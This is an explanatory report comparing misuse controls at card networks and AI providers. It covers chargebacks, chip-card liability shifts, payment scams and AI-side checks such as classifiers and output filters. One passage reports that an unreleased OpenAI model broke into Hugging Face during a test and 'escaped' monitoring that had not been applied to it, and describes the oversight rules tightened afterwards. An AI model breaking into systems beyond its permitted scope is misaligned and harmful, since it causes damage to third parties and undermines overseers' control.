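# Misuse Controls for Harms That Cannot Be Reversed After Detection

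## How misuse is caught at a card network and at an AI provider

Misuse controls are the measures a company takes against people who use its service to cause harm. Banks and card networks have used them for decades, mostly against thieves who pay with other people's cards. AI providers, which let others use the models they run through an app or a programming interface, have newer controls against users who want help with break-ins, fraud or weapons. Both kinds of company screen what comes in, watch for suspicious patterns and shut out offenders, but late detection is more useful to a bank because it can usually still refund the cardholder three weeks after a fraudulent payment. If a provider finds a dangerous answer in its logs after three weeks, it can close the account but cannot take back the answer.

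### One card payment

A card payment involves a buyer, a merchant and two banks. The issuer gave the buyer the card, and the acquirer handles card payments for the merchant. The card network connects the two banks. In the first step, authorisation, the merchant sends a request through the acquirer and the network to the issuer, which sends back an approval or a refusal by the same route. The US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service describes this route in *How CAS Works*, a guide to the service through which federal agencies accept cards.

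When an issuer approves a card transaction, it places a hold on the funds but does not yet move any money. *Card transaction flow*, an outline by the bank Cross River, describes the next steps. In clearing, the merchant submits the transaction and the acquirer sends the file through the network to the issuer. In settlement, the issuer pays the network, which pays the acquirer. When the merchant is a federal agency, it receives its money the next day.

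A merchant can cancel a card payment at no charge until it clears, which is the last point at which anyone can stop the money. No funds have moved before then, so there is nothing to dispute. According to *Authorization vs Clearing vs Settlement*, documentation from the payment processor Payneteasy, a hold lasts up to 7 days on a debit card and up to 28 on a credit card. In a shop, a thief leaves with the goods seconds after authorisation, so the issuer's decision to approve or decline is the only chance to stop the theft. An online merchant can still stop it until the parcel ships.

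Fraud is often discovered only after these steps, when the payment can no longer be stopped. Issuers spot some of it themselves, but *Payment Card Dispute Flow*, which the University of Illinois wrote for its own merchants, explains that a dispute starts when the cardholder contacts the issuing bank. Cardholders do that when they find a purchase on their statement that they never made. The issuer can then begin a chargeback, which takes the value of the disputed payment back from the merchant. Card networks can tolerate late discovery because chargebacks can recover the money after the payment has gone through.

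### One request to an AI model

A request to an AI model passes through a similar series of checks, but much faster. The provider can first run the request through a classifier, a separate model that scores it for signs of misuse. If the request passes, the main model answers it, or refuses if trained to do so. A second check can examine the answer before the user sees it. The provider may also store the exchange, and software or staff may review it later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company prepares for the most dangerous capabilities of its models, covers all of these measures. Its examples include refusal training, automatic blocking of requests and answers, human review where automatic blocking is not possible, and permanent bans.

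An AI provider can stop an answer only before it reaches the user. Many services display text while the model is still producing it, so the provider loses the chance to stop each sentence as it appears. After that, the provider still controls the account but not the content. A card payment has a hold, a period of days after the purchase is approved and before the merchant receives the money. AI answers have no such delay, but a provider can create one by holding a doubtful answer until a person approves it, which makes honest users wait too.

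AI providers have more time to intervene when the model is an agent, meaning one that works through long tasks with software tools. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened the monitoring of its own research systems after an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Under the new rules, OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped and so had not been running the monitoring on it. A 30-minute limit is quick for a task that takes all day, but far too slow for a single answer,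 which a user can read and copy in a minute.

It is harder to say when an AI provider usually learns of misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new AI laws, lists the ways the company may learn of a safety incident: automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. It gives no typical delay, and any average would leave out the cases nobody ever finds. A defrauded cardholder receives a statement and has a financial reason to complain, while a user who got the harmful help they asked for has no reason to. The eventual victim never saw the exchange and may not know that a model was involved.

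### False positives and false negatives

Any check on payments or requests can produce false positives, where it treats legitimate use as misuse, and false negatives, where it lets misuse through. An honest buyer whose card is declined can often pay another way or call the bank. At an AI provider, a false positive can leave a vaccine researcher without an answer about a virus, or a security engineer without help testing an employer's network.

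Because serious misuse is rare, catching more of it is hard to balance against wrongly flagging honest requests. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 requests in a million are malicious, and a classifier catches nine of them but also flags 1 percent of honest requests, or about 10,000. Its recall, the share of misuse it catches, is 90 percent, but its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is below 0.1 percent. A provider that acted on every flag would turn away about 1,100 honest users for each malicious one. OpenAI lists both measures among its possible tests for monitoring systems, and this example shows why using only one would be misleading.

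If a card issuer can repair most of the damage from a missed fraud, missing one does less harm, but wrongly refusing an honest customer does as much harm as before. The issuer can therefore let more doubtful payments through. An AI provider that cannot repair the harm from missed misuse has reason to accept more wrong refusals than a bank would.

### Reversal, compensation and containment

People loosely use "undoing" a fraud to mean reversal, compensation, or containment. Reversal restores the situation that existed before the misuse. Compensation pays the victim for the loss but shifts it to someone else. Containment stops released money or information from causing further harm but does not recall it.

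A stolen card can lead to reversal, compensation or containment. If the merchant notices the fraud before shipping a laptop and cancels the hold, the transaction is reversed and everyone is back where they started. If the thief already has the laptop and the issuer takes the money back from the merchant, the cardholder may well regard the matter as reversed, but this is compensation because the loss has moved to the merchant. Blocking the card is containment because it stops the thief from making more purchases with it.

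Whether card fraud or AI misuse can be reversed therefore depends on the stage it has reached. For an AI model there are four stages: the user has access to the model, receives information, uses that information, and does harm with it. The provider controls access, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break the rules may lose it. The provider cannot take back information the user has already received. Others, such as an email provider's filter, a laboratory supplier or the police, can sometimes prevent its use, though they may have no connection to the AI provider. What can be done after the harm depends on whether the victim has lost money, privacy or life.

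| Case | What the offender has received | Who can still prevent its use | What remains possible after the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase with a stolen card | A card number, worthless once the issuer blocks the card | The issuer at authorisation; the merchant before shipping | The cardholder gets the money back; someone else bears the loss |
| Phishing email (a message that tricks the reader into giving up a password or money) | A persuasive text that works on many recipients | Mail filters; a wary recipient | New passwords and sometimes recovery of money; the attacker keeps whatever he has read |
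| Exploit for an unpatched flaw (code that breaks in through a software error with no fix installed) | Working code, worthless on every machine that later gets the fix | Defenders who isolate or repair the system | Operators can rebuild the system; copied data stays copied |
| Fake intimate image | The image itself | Platforms that block the upload | Removal of copies; viewers have already seen it |
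| Advice on a pathogen | Laboratory knowledge that stays valid | Suppliers who refuse materials; police | Treatment and limits on the spread; nothing restores the dead |

In all five cases the offender keeps what he has learned. In some of them that hardly matters, because the information refers to something its owner can change. A card issuer can replace a stolen card number, and a software company can repair the flaw an exploit depends on. There is no similar remedy when the information concerns biology or the face of a person in a fake image, because neither can be replaced.

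The cases also differ in how much must happen between the answer and the harm. A fake intimate image only has to be sent, and many victims would say the harm began when the file was created. Advice on a pathogen can lead to an outbreak only after much more work. OpenAI's biological tests divide making a weapon into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and someone who gets help with one must still complete the others. The pathogen case therefore leaves the most time to intervene, although it has the worst possible outcome. That time is useful only if somebody knows there is something to look for, and the provider may be the only party that has seen a warning sign.

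### OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 explicitly considers irreversibility. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely, and prepares safeguards for it, if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can describe a causal path from the model to the harm. It must be measurable. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be net new, meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that once the outcome occurs, people either feel its severe harms at once or cannot escape them because no feasible remedy exists.

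OpenAI tests for severity and irreversibility separately, and the five cases show why it should. The harm from a fake intimate image is among the hardest to reverse, but it falls far below OpenAI's bar for severity, as does the harm from a stolen card. A pathogen that spreads easily could meet both tests, and OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, along with cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It left out persuasion, saying the risk does not fit the criteria.

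The word "or" means the criterion also covers sudden harms that someone could repair afterwards. Waiting for the harm to appear is a poor plan whether the harm is sudden or irreversible. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly explains that the five criteria identify risks for which the company should prepare in advance. Safeguards must therefore be in place before release at the "High" level of capability, and already during development at the "Critical" level. The criterion concerns outcomes rather than answers, so it helps OpenAI choose which dangers to prepare for but does not settle which requests to block.

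The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026, does not repeat the criterion. It defines the risks it covers by size, including those in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the older document's and does not depend on whether the harm can be remedied. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risks OpenAI had previously set aside, but notes that monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand.

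OpenAI has not dropped the criterion, however. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and it continued to apply the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. By then OpenAI had also announced that it was rewriting the framework. It appears not to have published the new version by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the criterion will survive.

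### GovAI's Misuse Chain

A simpler scheme comes from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, divides misuse into three successive stages and assigns a type of measure to each. Capabilities interventions keep malicious people from getting the abilities they need. Harm mitigation applies while someone is misusing those abilities and causing harm. Harm response follows, when offenders face consequences and victims receive remedies.

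Their worked example is the fake intimate image. A company can prevent users from receiving such an image by blocking its image generator from producing sexual pictures, and by not releasing the model for download, so that users cannot remove the block. Social media platforms can contain the image by identifying it and stopping people from sharing it. Afterwards, the company can revoke the offender's access, and in some cases, such as images of minors, the courts can punish the offender. Punishment deters the next offender but does not undo the fact that people have seen the picture.

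Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene at later stages of the chain when that works. Earlier measures tend to restrict legitimate users as well, a problem they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. For example, a language model that may not write about violence cannot help with a crime novel. They see the strongest case for restricting capabilities when the harm is especially significant, when other measures do little on their own, or when the restriction can be narrow enough to spare most honest users. Irreversibility bears on the second condition, because a remedy that cannot restore anything does little on its own.

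They single out publishing a model for anyone to download as a decision that is impossible to undo, even if severe harm follows. A provider that keeps the model on its own servers can at least close an account, but it cannot cut off people who have their own copies.

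## Chargebacks and the shifting of fraud liability

When a card payment is fraudulent, consumer law limits how much of the loss the issuer can pass to the cardholder. The card network's contracts determine whether the issuer can recover the money from the merchant instead. Because these rules do not always match, an issuer may have to refund a customer without being able to recover the money from anyone.

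### What a US cardholder can lose

A US credit cardholder can lose at most $50 to a thief, and owes nothing if the thief used only the card's details, online or by telephone. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, the consumer finance regulator's text of the rule with official commentary, explains that an issuer can hold a cardholder liable only if it has supplied some means of identifying the person using the card. A card number does not identify the user. Issuers may also waive the $50.

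With a debit card, the limit depends on how quickly the customer reports the loss. *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), sets it at $50 for customers who tell the bank within two business days of learning that the card is missing, and $500 for those who take longer. A customer who does not report a fraudulent payment within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it can also lose whatever the thief takes after that, without a cap, if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented the loss.

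Late reporting costs customers less than many banks have assumed. Sonbuchner (2021), in *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*, describes a customer who loses a debit card on January 1 and notices the same day. A thief spends $400 with it on January 2. The bank sends the statement on February 5, and the customer reports the theft on April 30, well after the 60-day deadline. He owes only $50 because the thief stopped after one day.

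The customer often gets the money back before anyone has established what happened. A bank has 10 business days to resolve a debit card claim. It can take 45 days, or 90 for purchases at a merchant's terminal, if it credits the account in the meantime. The bank must refund any payment it cannot show the customer authorised. Credit card customers can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, for up to 90 days. These rules cover payments the customer did not authorise, so many victims of bank transfer scams are less protected because they sent the money themselves.

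### How a chargeback proceeds

After a complaint, the issuer either absorbs the loss or pursues the merchant. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) describes the chargeback process. If the issuer believes that the network's rules make the merchant liable, it opens a chargeback. The network screens the claim and forwards it to the acquirer, which takes the money from the merchant's account and returns it to the issuer. The merchant can accept the chargeback or send evidence against it through the acquirer and the network. If they still disagree, either side can ask the network to arbitrate, and the network decides who pays.

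Visa uses a shorter process for fraud. Visa (2016) announced that it would decide fraud disputes automatically from its own rules and let merchants respond only on certain grounds. A merchant can show, for example, that it has already refunded the customer, that the cardholder has dropped the complaint, or that it has "compelling evidence" against the claim. The merchant's side has 30 days to contest the dispute, the issuer has 30 days to answer, and there are 10 more days to take the case to arbitration. According to an outline by the payment processor Valitor, the acquirer decides whether to go to arbitration, since the issuer already holds the money.

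Merchants recover little of the money they lose to fraud chargebacks by contesting them. In the year to September 2016, merchants initially lost 9.65 cents to fraud chargebacks for every $100 of card sales that Hayashi and colleagues examined. They won back about 18 percent of that, which left a final loss of 7.87 cents.

The issuer also has a deadline for charging the merchant. Elavon's *Chargeback reason codes*, a guide from another payment processor, lists 120 days from the transaction for the most common type of Mastercard fraud claim. The $50 limit on a credit cardholder's loss has no such deadline. If a cardholder first notices a fraudulent charge after six months, the issuer must still refund everything above $50 but can no longer charge the merchant.

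### A 100-dollar purchase

Suppose a thief uses a stolen debit card number to buy $100 headphones from an online shop that paid $70 for them. The cardholder reports the payment three weeks later, and the card issuer charges it back.

| | Before the theft | After the purchase | After the chargeback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardholder | $100 | Nothing | $100 |
| Shop | Headphones | $100 | Nothing |
| Thief | Nothing | Headphones | Headphones |

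The cardholder has the $100 back, but the shop has lost the $70 it paid for the headphones, or $100 if it could have sold them to someone else. If the issuer had been liable instead, the shop would have kept its $100 and the issuer would have lost $100. Neither outcome returns the headphones, so the chargeback is mostly compensation. It would be a reversal only if the shop also got the headphones back.

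A chargeback also does nothing to the thief, who can sell the headphones and try another card number.

### What a chargeback needs

Chargebacks depend on the victim noticing the fraud, and a cardholder who overlooks a small charge on a statement will never dispute it. They also depend on the loss being measurable. If $100 is stolen, nobody has to estimate the harm, and a $100 refund makes up for it exactly.

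A chargeback also requires someone who is able to pay. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* describes a shopper who buys a spa's gift card at a grocery store in November and discovers in February that the spa is bankrupt. She has 120 days from the purchase to dispute it. Because she paid the grocer, her claim is on a business that still exists. If she had bought the card from the spa, there might have been little money left to collect.

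Finally, contracts bind every party before a dispute arises. To accept cards, merchants must agree to let their acquirer debit them under the network's rules, so an issuer can recover $100 without a lawsuit that would cost far more.

An AI provider has no comparable arrangement with the people its model might help someone harm, most of whom have no contract with the provider. A court may still make the provider pay, but the claimant first has to prove the loss and the model's part in it.

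### False disputes

Because refunds are easy to claim, some cardholders dispute purchases they made themselves. The merchant can then lose both the goods and the payment. False claims made up 4.5 percent of fraud dollars in a survey for PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), about double the share a year earlier. The true figure is probably higher, since a false claim that succeeds is recorded as ordinary fraud.

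A debit card issuer may not make the customer file a police report or visit a branch before it starts investigating a disputed payment. Once it has made a refund final, it cannot take the money back, even if it later finds that the customer authorised the payment. According to Sonbuchner, examiners found that banks had trouble with this rule.

The opposite danger is that a bank turns away valid claims. In 2019, the CFPB took action against USAA Federal Savings Bank over its treatment of customers who disputed payments to payday lenders. Staff warned these customers that they might lose their accounts if the bank found against them, and that lying to a bank could mean 30 years in prison. Such warnings may deter some false claims, but they may also deter honest victims. The bank also rejected claims merely because the customer had dealt with the same merchant before. The CFPB found that a reasonable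 review of the bank's own records would have supported many of the claims.

False disputes also blur the fraud figures that banks use to judge their controls and to train detection systems.

### The chip-card rule of October 2015

A liability shift moves fraud losses to whichever party has not adopted a specified safeguard. The best-known US example concerns chip cards, which use a technology called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. The magnetic stripe on an older card holds fixed data, so a criminal who copies the stripe can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for every payment, so a copied code is useless for the next one.

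Chips help only if the issuer puts them on cards and the merchant buys terminals that can read them. In several countries governments pushed both to do so, but in the United States the card networks changed their contracts instead. Before October 1, 2015, issuers generally bore the loss from counterfeit cards used in shops. From that date, the merchant bore the loss if the card had a chip and the terminal could not read it. The issuer still bore it in every other case, including when both had adopted chips.

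The networks let petrol stations keep the old rule until at least October 2020. Mastercard, American Express and Discover also shifted some losses from lost and stolen cards, but Visa did not. Some merchants had bought terminals in time but were liable while they waited for the certification they needed to switch them on. Visa later gave merchants some relief by barring counterfeit chargebacks under $25 and allowing no more than 10 per account.

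### What merchants lost in the first year

Hayashi and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Banks of Kansas City and Chicago compared the year ending in September 2014 with the year ending in September 2016. Payment processors gave them totals covering a little over 20 percent of US signature-based card payments on the Visa and Mastercard networks in the first year and about 30 percent in the second. The researchers measured losses in basis points, where one basis point is one cent of fraud per $100 of payments.

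For signature payments made in person, merchants' fraud loss rate rose more than sixfold, from 1.02 to 6.88 basis points. The rate rose from 1.41 to 17.18 at department stores and similar shops, but only from 0.98 to 2.59 at restaurants. In the second year, merchants lost 9.24 basis points on magnetic-stripe payments and about 0.02 on chip payments.

The difference in merchants' own losses between chip and stripe payments, a factor of more than 400, overstates how much fraud chips prevented, because the issuer generally bears any fraud that still occurs when a merchant uses a chip terminal. Federal Reserve figures for 2016, which the study cites in a footnote, include everyone's losses. They put total fraud on credit cards at 12.2 basis points for chip payments and 16.0 for stripe payments. For debit cards the rates were 2.71 and 5.86. The fraud rate for chip payments was thus lower by about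 a quarter on credit cards and by about half on debit cards.

Even the smaller difference may not be due entirely to chips, because criminals could have moved some of their fraud from shops that used chips to shops that still relied on stripes.

Most of the sixfold rise came from losses shifting from issuers to merchants, since total fraud on magnetic-stripe payments did not increase over the period. But the loss rate at petrol stations also rose, from 1.31 to 5.28 basis points, even though the new rule did not yet apply to them. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that criminals were exploiting magnetic stripes more heavily while they still could.

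The shift did give merchants a reason to adopt chips. Department stores and grocers had the highest losses on magnetic-stripe payments, at 25.43 and 12.56 basis points, and they had also adopted chips more widely than restaurants or travel companies. Chips accounted for 46 percent of in-person sales at grocers but only 13 percent at restaurants.

### Counterfeit fraud since the change

Determining whether fraud itself fell requires data on all parties' losses over a longer period. The Kansas City Fed published such figures for debit cards in February 2025, and *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) extended them to 2023. Both separate dual-message networks from single-message networks. Dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, send one message to authorise a payment and another to clear it, and their customers traditionally signed for purchases.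 Single-message networks, such as STAR and NYCE, do both with one message. They grew out of cash machine networks, and their customers traditionally enter a PIN.

| In-person debit fraud, in basis points | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, dual-message | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Counterfeit cards, single-message | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen cards, dual-message | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
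| Lost or stolen cards, single-message | 1.1 | about 1.6 | about 2.2 |

On dual-message networks, the counterfeit fraud rate fell to 6.6 basis points in 2017, then climbed back to about its 2015 level by 2021, even though the share of in-person debit payments made with chips rose from under 5 percent to nearly 90 percent by 2022. On single-message networks, the rate rose to 4.4 basis points, then dropped well below its starting point. These figures cover only larger banks, which handle more than two-thirds of this spending, and depend on an assumption about how those banks' payments were split between in-store and online purchases.

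Card networks have advertised large falls in counterfeit fraud after the switch to chips. These claims need not contradict these figures, because fraud can fall steeply at merchants with chip terminals while criminals take their counterfeit cards to merchants without them. The results also depend on the dates compared. On dual-message networks, the fraud rate had fallen by more than a quarter by 2017, but by 2021 it was slightly above where it had started. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) had only the early data and found that in-person card fraud dropped from 12.2 to 9.3 basis points between 2015 and 2016. King thought the United States might be following Britain and France.

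The main weakness was that cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals attach hidden readers to cash machines and fuel pumps, copy the stripes and make cards with deliberately damaged chips. When a terminal cannot read the chip, it may read the stripe instead. The Kansas City Fed thinks this may partly explain the rise after 2017 but lacks the data to be sure. In Australia and France, the counterfeit rate in 2021 was only about 0.1 basis points.

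### The role of PINs

A chip protects against copies of a card but does not stop a thief from using the real one. Many countries therefore introduced chips together with PINs. US credit card and dual-message debit networks paired the chip with a signature, then dropped the signature requirement in 2018. Losses from lost and stolen cards on dual-message debit networks nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021. In Australia and France, losses from lost and stolen cards were below 1 basis point in 2021.

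US merchants also lost far less to fraud when customers used a PIN. In the 2018 study by Hayashi and colleagues, fraud chargebacks on in-person payments were 8.24 basis points with a signature and less than 0.02 on PIN debit networks. Magnetic-stripe payments with a PIN had almost no chargebacks, even without a chip. Like the chip figures, these leave out fraud that issuers paid for. PIN networks usually have no chargeback process and instead record corrections as adjustments.

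Total fraud on debit cards is better evidence, and it is also lower on the PIN networks. In 2023, in-person fraud was 5.1 basis points on single-message networks and 14.2 on dual-message ones. The PIN is probably one reason, but people may also use the two types of network in different places and for different purchases. PINs do not prevent all fraud. King found that British losses from lost and stolen cards roughly doubled despite PINs, from £44.2 million in 2010 to £92.5 million in 2017.

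### Did the fraud move online?

Chips don't prevent fraud in online purchases, where no terminal reads the card. When counterfeiting becomes harder, criminals may use stolen card numbers online instead.

This happened in other countries. In Britain, counterfeit fraud had fallen to £47.6 million by 2010, when the switch to chips was complete, and halved again by 2017. Meanwhile remote fraud, mostly online, grew to £409.4 million. The overall fraud rate barely moved, from 7.4 to 7.0 basis points. In Australia, remote fraud rose sharply in 2014, just after the networks shifted liability, and by 2017 it made up 85 percent of card fraud. Remote fraud grew partly because online shopping did, since more purchases mean more fraud even if each purchase is no riskier.

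The US evidence is weaker. The Federal Reserve's December 2025 report, *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, presents chip cards as an example of better security in one place moving fraud to another. But *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found no surge in remote fraud. On dual-message networks, the remote fraud rate rose from 14.3 to 16.9 basis points between 2013 and 2015, before the new rule could have had much effect. It then rose by less than 2 basis points over the next two years.

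Hayashi offers two explanations. American criminals could still copy stripes and use stolen cards without a PIN, so they had less reason to move online. US companies had also built defences against online fraud by then, because online shopping was much bigger in 2015 than when other countries introduced chips. We cannot rule out some displacement without knowing what would have happened otherwise, but the rates show no clear break in 2015.

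Fraud did move online in the sense that more shopping took place there. Remote purchases on dual-message debit networks increased fivefold between 2011 and 2021, to $1.8 trillion. Remote payments have higher fraud rates than payments in shops, so this growth alone would have raised total fraud. By 2023, remote payments accounted for 54.3 percent of debit card fraud, and their fraud rate had risen again, by more than 10 basis points on single-message networks in two years.

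### 3-D Secure

Online merchants usually bear the loss from fraud, but they can shift it to the card issuer by using 3-D Secure. The issuer then checks the buyer's identity during the purchase, for example with a one-time password or a fingerprint. If the issuer confirms the buyer and the payment is still fraudulent, the issuer pays.

The chip rule penalises merchants without the right terminal, whereas 3-D Secure rewards merchants that ask for the check. It also places the loss on the company that carried out the check and could have refused the payment. But a merchant that no longer pays for fraud may look for it less carefully.

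France offers some evidence that this reduces fraud. In 2017, 73 percent of French merchants supported 3-D Secure, which covered 41 percent of remote payments. King puts the fraud rate on the domestic payments it covered at 6 basis points, close to the average for all French cards. According to Hayashi, France's overall remote fraud rate was still above 20 basis points until 2020. The comparison is imperfect because the higher figure is not limited to domestic payments, and merchants may not use 3-D Secure on a representative mix of purchases. Still, French remote fraud fell sharply in 2016 and 2017 as stronger identity checks spread.

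Fraud also declined in Britain and Australia, where 3-D Secure is common. Companies there were also introducing real-time monitoring, codes that replace card numbers, and other measures at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. US merchants have adopted 3-D Secure less widely, and in 2023 the remote fraud rate on both kinds of US debit network was above Australia's 19.2 basis points and the European Economic Area's 10.3. None of this evidence separates the effect of the liability shift from that of the identity check.

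### Less fraud or a different payer?

The strongest evidence that fraud fell comes from counterfeiting in Britain and France. In the United States, counterfeit fraud fell on single-message debit networks, but only after 2017, and chips may not have been the only cause. On dual-message networks, the early improvement did not last. The large differences in US merchants' losses after October 2015, both between years and between stripe and chip, came mainly from the rule about who pays for fraud.

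Total US debit card fraud rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve. Over the same period, the issuers' share of the losses fell from 59.8 to 28.3 percent, while the merchants' share grew from 38.3 to 49.9 percent. *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, by the Merchants Payments Coalition, a retail lobby group, blames the card networks for this shift and adds that merchants already pay towards the banks' fraud losses through card fees.

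Multiplying the shares by the totals shows that issuers' losses per dollar of spending hardly changed, from about 4.7 basis points in 2011 to 5.0 in 2023, while merchants' losses rose from about 3.0 to 8.8. Merchants and cardholders bore nearly all the additional fraud. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the increase for merchants to the growth of online shopping, where they were already liable.

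Cardholders' share of the losses rose from almost nothing to 21.8 percent. Much of this came from prepaid cards, which lost more than 3 percent of their value to fraud in 2023. Cardholders bore over half of those losses. Their losses also grew on ordinary debit cards, although neither the law nor the networks' consumer protection rules changed between 2011 and 2021. The Kansas City Fed suggests that customers may have reported fraud later or that banks may have become stricter about refunds, and says the cause needs more research. In either case, many cardholders did not get all their money back, even though the system was designed to refund them.

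## Payments that cannot be recalled

When a thief takes money by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency, the victim's bank cannot recover it through a chargeback. The bank must find the money before the thief moves it on, or pay the victim from its own funds.

### How a transfer becomes final

A payment is final once neither the payer nor the payer's bank can cancel it. Unlike merchants who accept cards, people with ordinary bank accounts have not agreed in advance to return disputed payments. After the receiving bank credits the account, the payer's bank can only send a recall request, which works if the receiving bank cooperates and the money is still in the account.

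Payments through instant systems become impossible to recall almost at once. Pix, run by Brazil's central bank, delivers payments within seconds, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025). Euro-area banks have had to settle instant transfers within ten seconds since October 2025, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*.

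Thieves then disperse the money through mules, people whose accounts receive stolen funds and pass them on. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes account takeovers with 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks. The victim's bank has to reach all of those banks before the money moves on.

Cryptocurrency is even harder to recover. Many computers keep a shared record of who owns which coins, and no bank can reverse an entry once the computers have confirmed it. The authorities may be able to freeze the coins if they pass through an exchange, a company that trades and stores them for customers. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in internet crime losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025, according to figures reproduced by ScamVerify, a company that sells scam checks.

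### Scams in which the customer makes the payment

In an authorised push payment scam, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. The FBI describes an older homebuyer in Missouri who received an email that seemed to come from the title company handling the purchase. The email contained instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudster's account.

Such scams get past checks that work well against stolen cards and passwords. European law requires strong customer authentication, which means confirming a payment with two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. A scam victim has both and uses them willingly, so the bank correctly identifies the customer but does not learn whether the payment will do what he expects. Asking him may not help, because he believes the criminal's story. Identity checks on AI users have a similar limit, since they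 can show who is asking but not what the person will do with the answer.

The European Central Bank and the EU's banking authority, the EBA, found in a joint report that strong authentication had reduced fraud, especially on cards (EBA, 2025). Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong authentication. The benefit was less clear for bank transfers. According to the trade publication Payment Expert (2025), manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, up sharply from 2023.

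Payment fraud in the area totalled €4.2 billion that year, or about €2 for every €100,000 paid. Fraudulent transfers made up €2.5 billion of this. *The future of fraud fighting* (nocash.ro, 2026) reports that they were only about €1 in every €100,000 transferred, but the total transferred includes very large payments between companies. Customers bore about 85 percent of the losses on transfers, compared with 38 percent on cards, according to PwC Legal.

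British losses are also shifting towards authorised scams. In 2025, losses from unauthorised payments, mostly card fraud, fell 5 percent to £703.4 million, while losses from authorised scams rose 19 percent to £576.4 million. Payment Expert (2026) adds that banks prevented another £1.68 billion in losses, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take. The 70p figure seems to exclude authorised scams, because including those losses would lower it to about 57p.

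### Checks before the money leaves

Name checks, warnings and holds are meant to prevent the loss. A name check compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. Britain's largest banks began using one, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. Such a check could expose a supposed title company whose account is in a stranger's name. It does not help if the seller of a nonexistent car gives the mule's real name, or if the criminal can explain the mismatch.

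Banks also warn customers about risky payments. Many British firms now tailor their warnings to the type of scam and the customer's risk, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK regulator commissioned. In the riskiest cases, specialist staff talk to the customer directly, which some call "breaking the spell".

The FBI gives similar warnings to victims of cryptocurrency investment scams. In Operation Level Up, agents use complaint data to find people whom scammers are still deceiving. They notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78 percent of them had not realised it was a scam. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, though nobody can observe how much more they would have sent without them.

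Instant payments leave banks little time to catch fraud, and a hold restores some of that time. A sending bank can delay a payment it doubts. In Brazil the receiving bank can also hold suspicious money for up to 72 hours, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*. If the bank concludes that the payment is fraudulent, it can reverse it completely by returning the whole sum. Holds also delay honest customers' payments.

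Brazil also caps Pix payments from unregistered devices at 200 reais each and 1,000 reais a day. The cap limits a thief's takings without anyone having to judge individual payments, but it does not protect a scam victim who pays from his own registered phone.

### Following the money

Once the money has arrived, a bank can freeze the receiving account. This stops the money from moving further, but the loss is not reversed until the bank sends the money back.

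Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, has had a return mechanism (MED) since 2021. After a customer disputes a payment, the payer's bank notifies the receiving bank, which blocks whatever money is left in the account and investigates. The original version covered only the first account that received the money, but criminals soon spread the money over other accounts. In 2025, banks recovered on average 9.3 percent of the value that customers disputed, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025).

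In the new version, MED 2.0, the central bank's system traces the later payments, identifies the most likely routes and sends the banks along those routes requests to block the funds. The banks have up to seven days to accept or reject a request. In the central bank's example, a victim loses 1,000 reais and the fraudster's account is already empty. The next four requests, to accounts further along, recover 200 reais, nothing, 50 reais and the remaining 750 reais.

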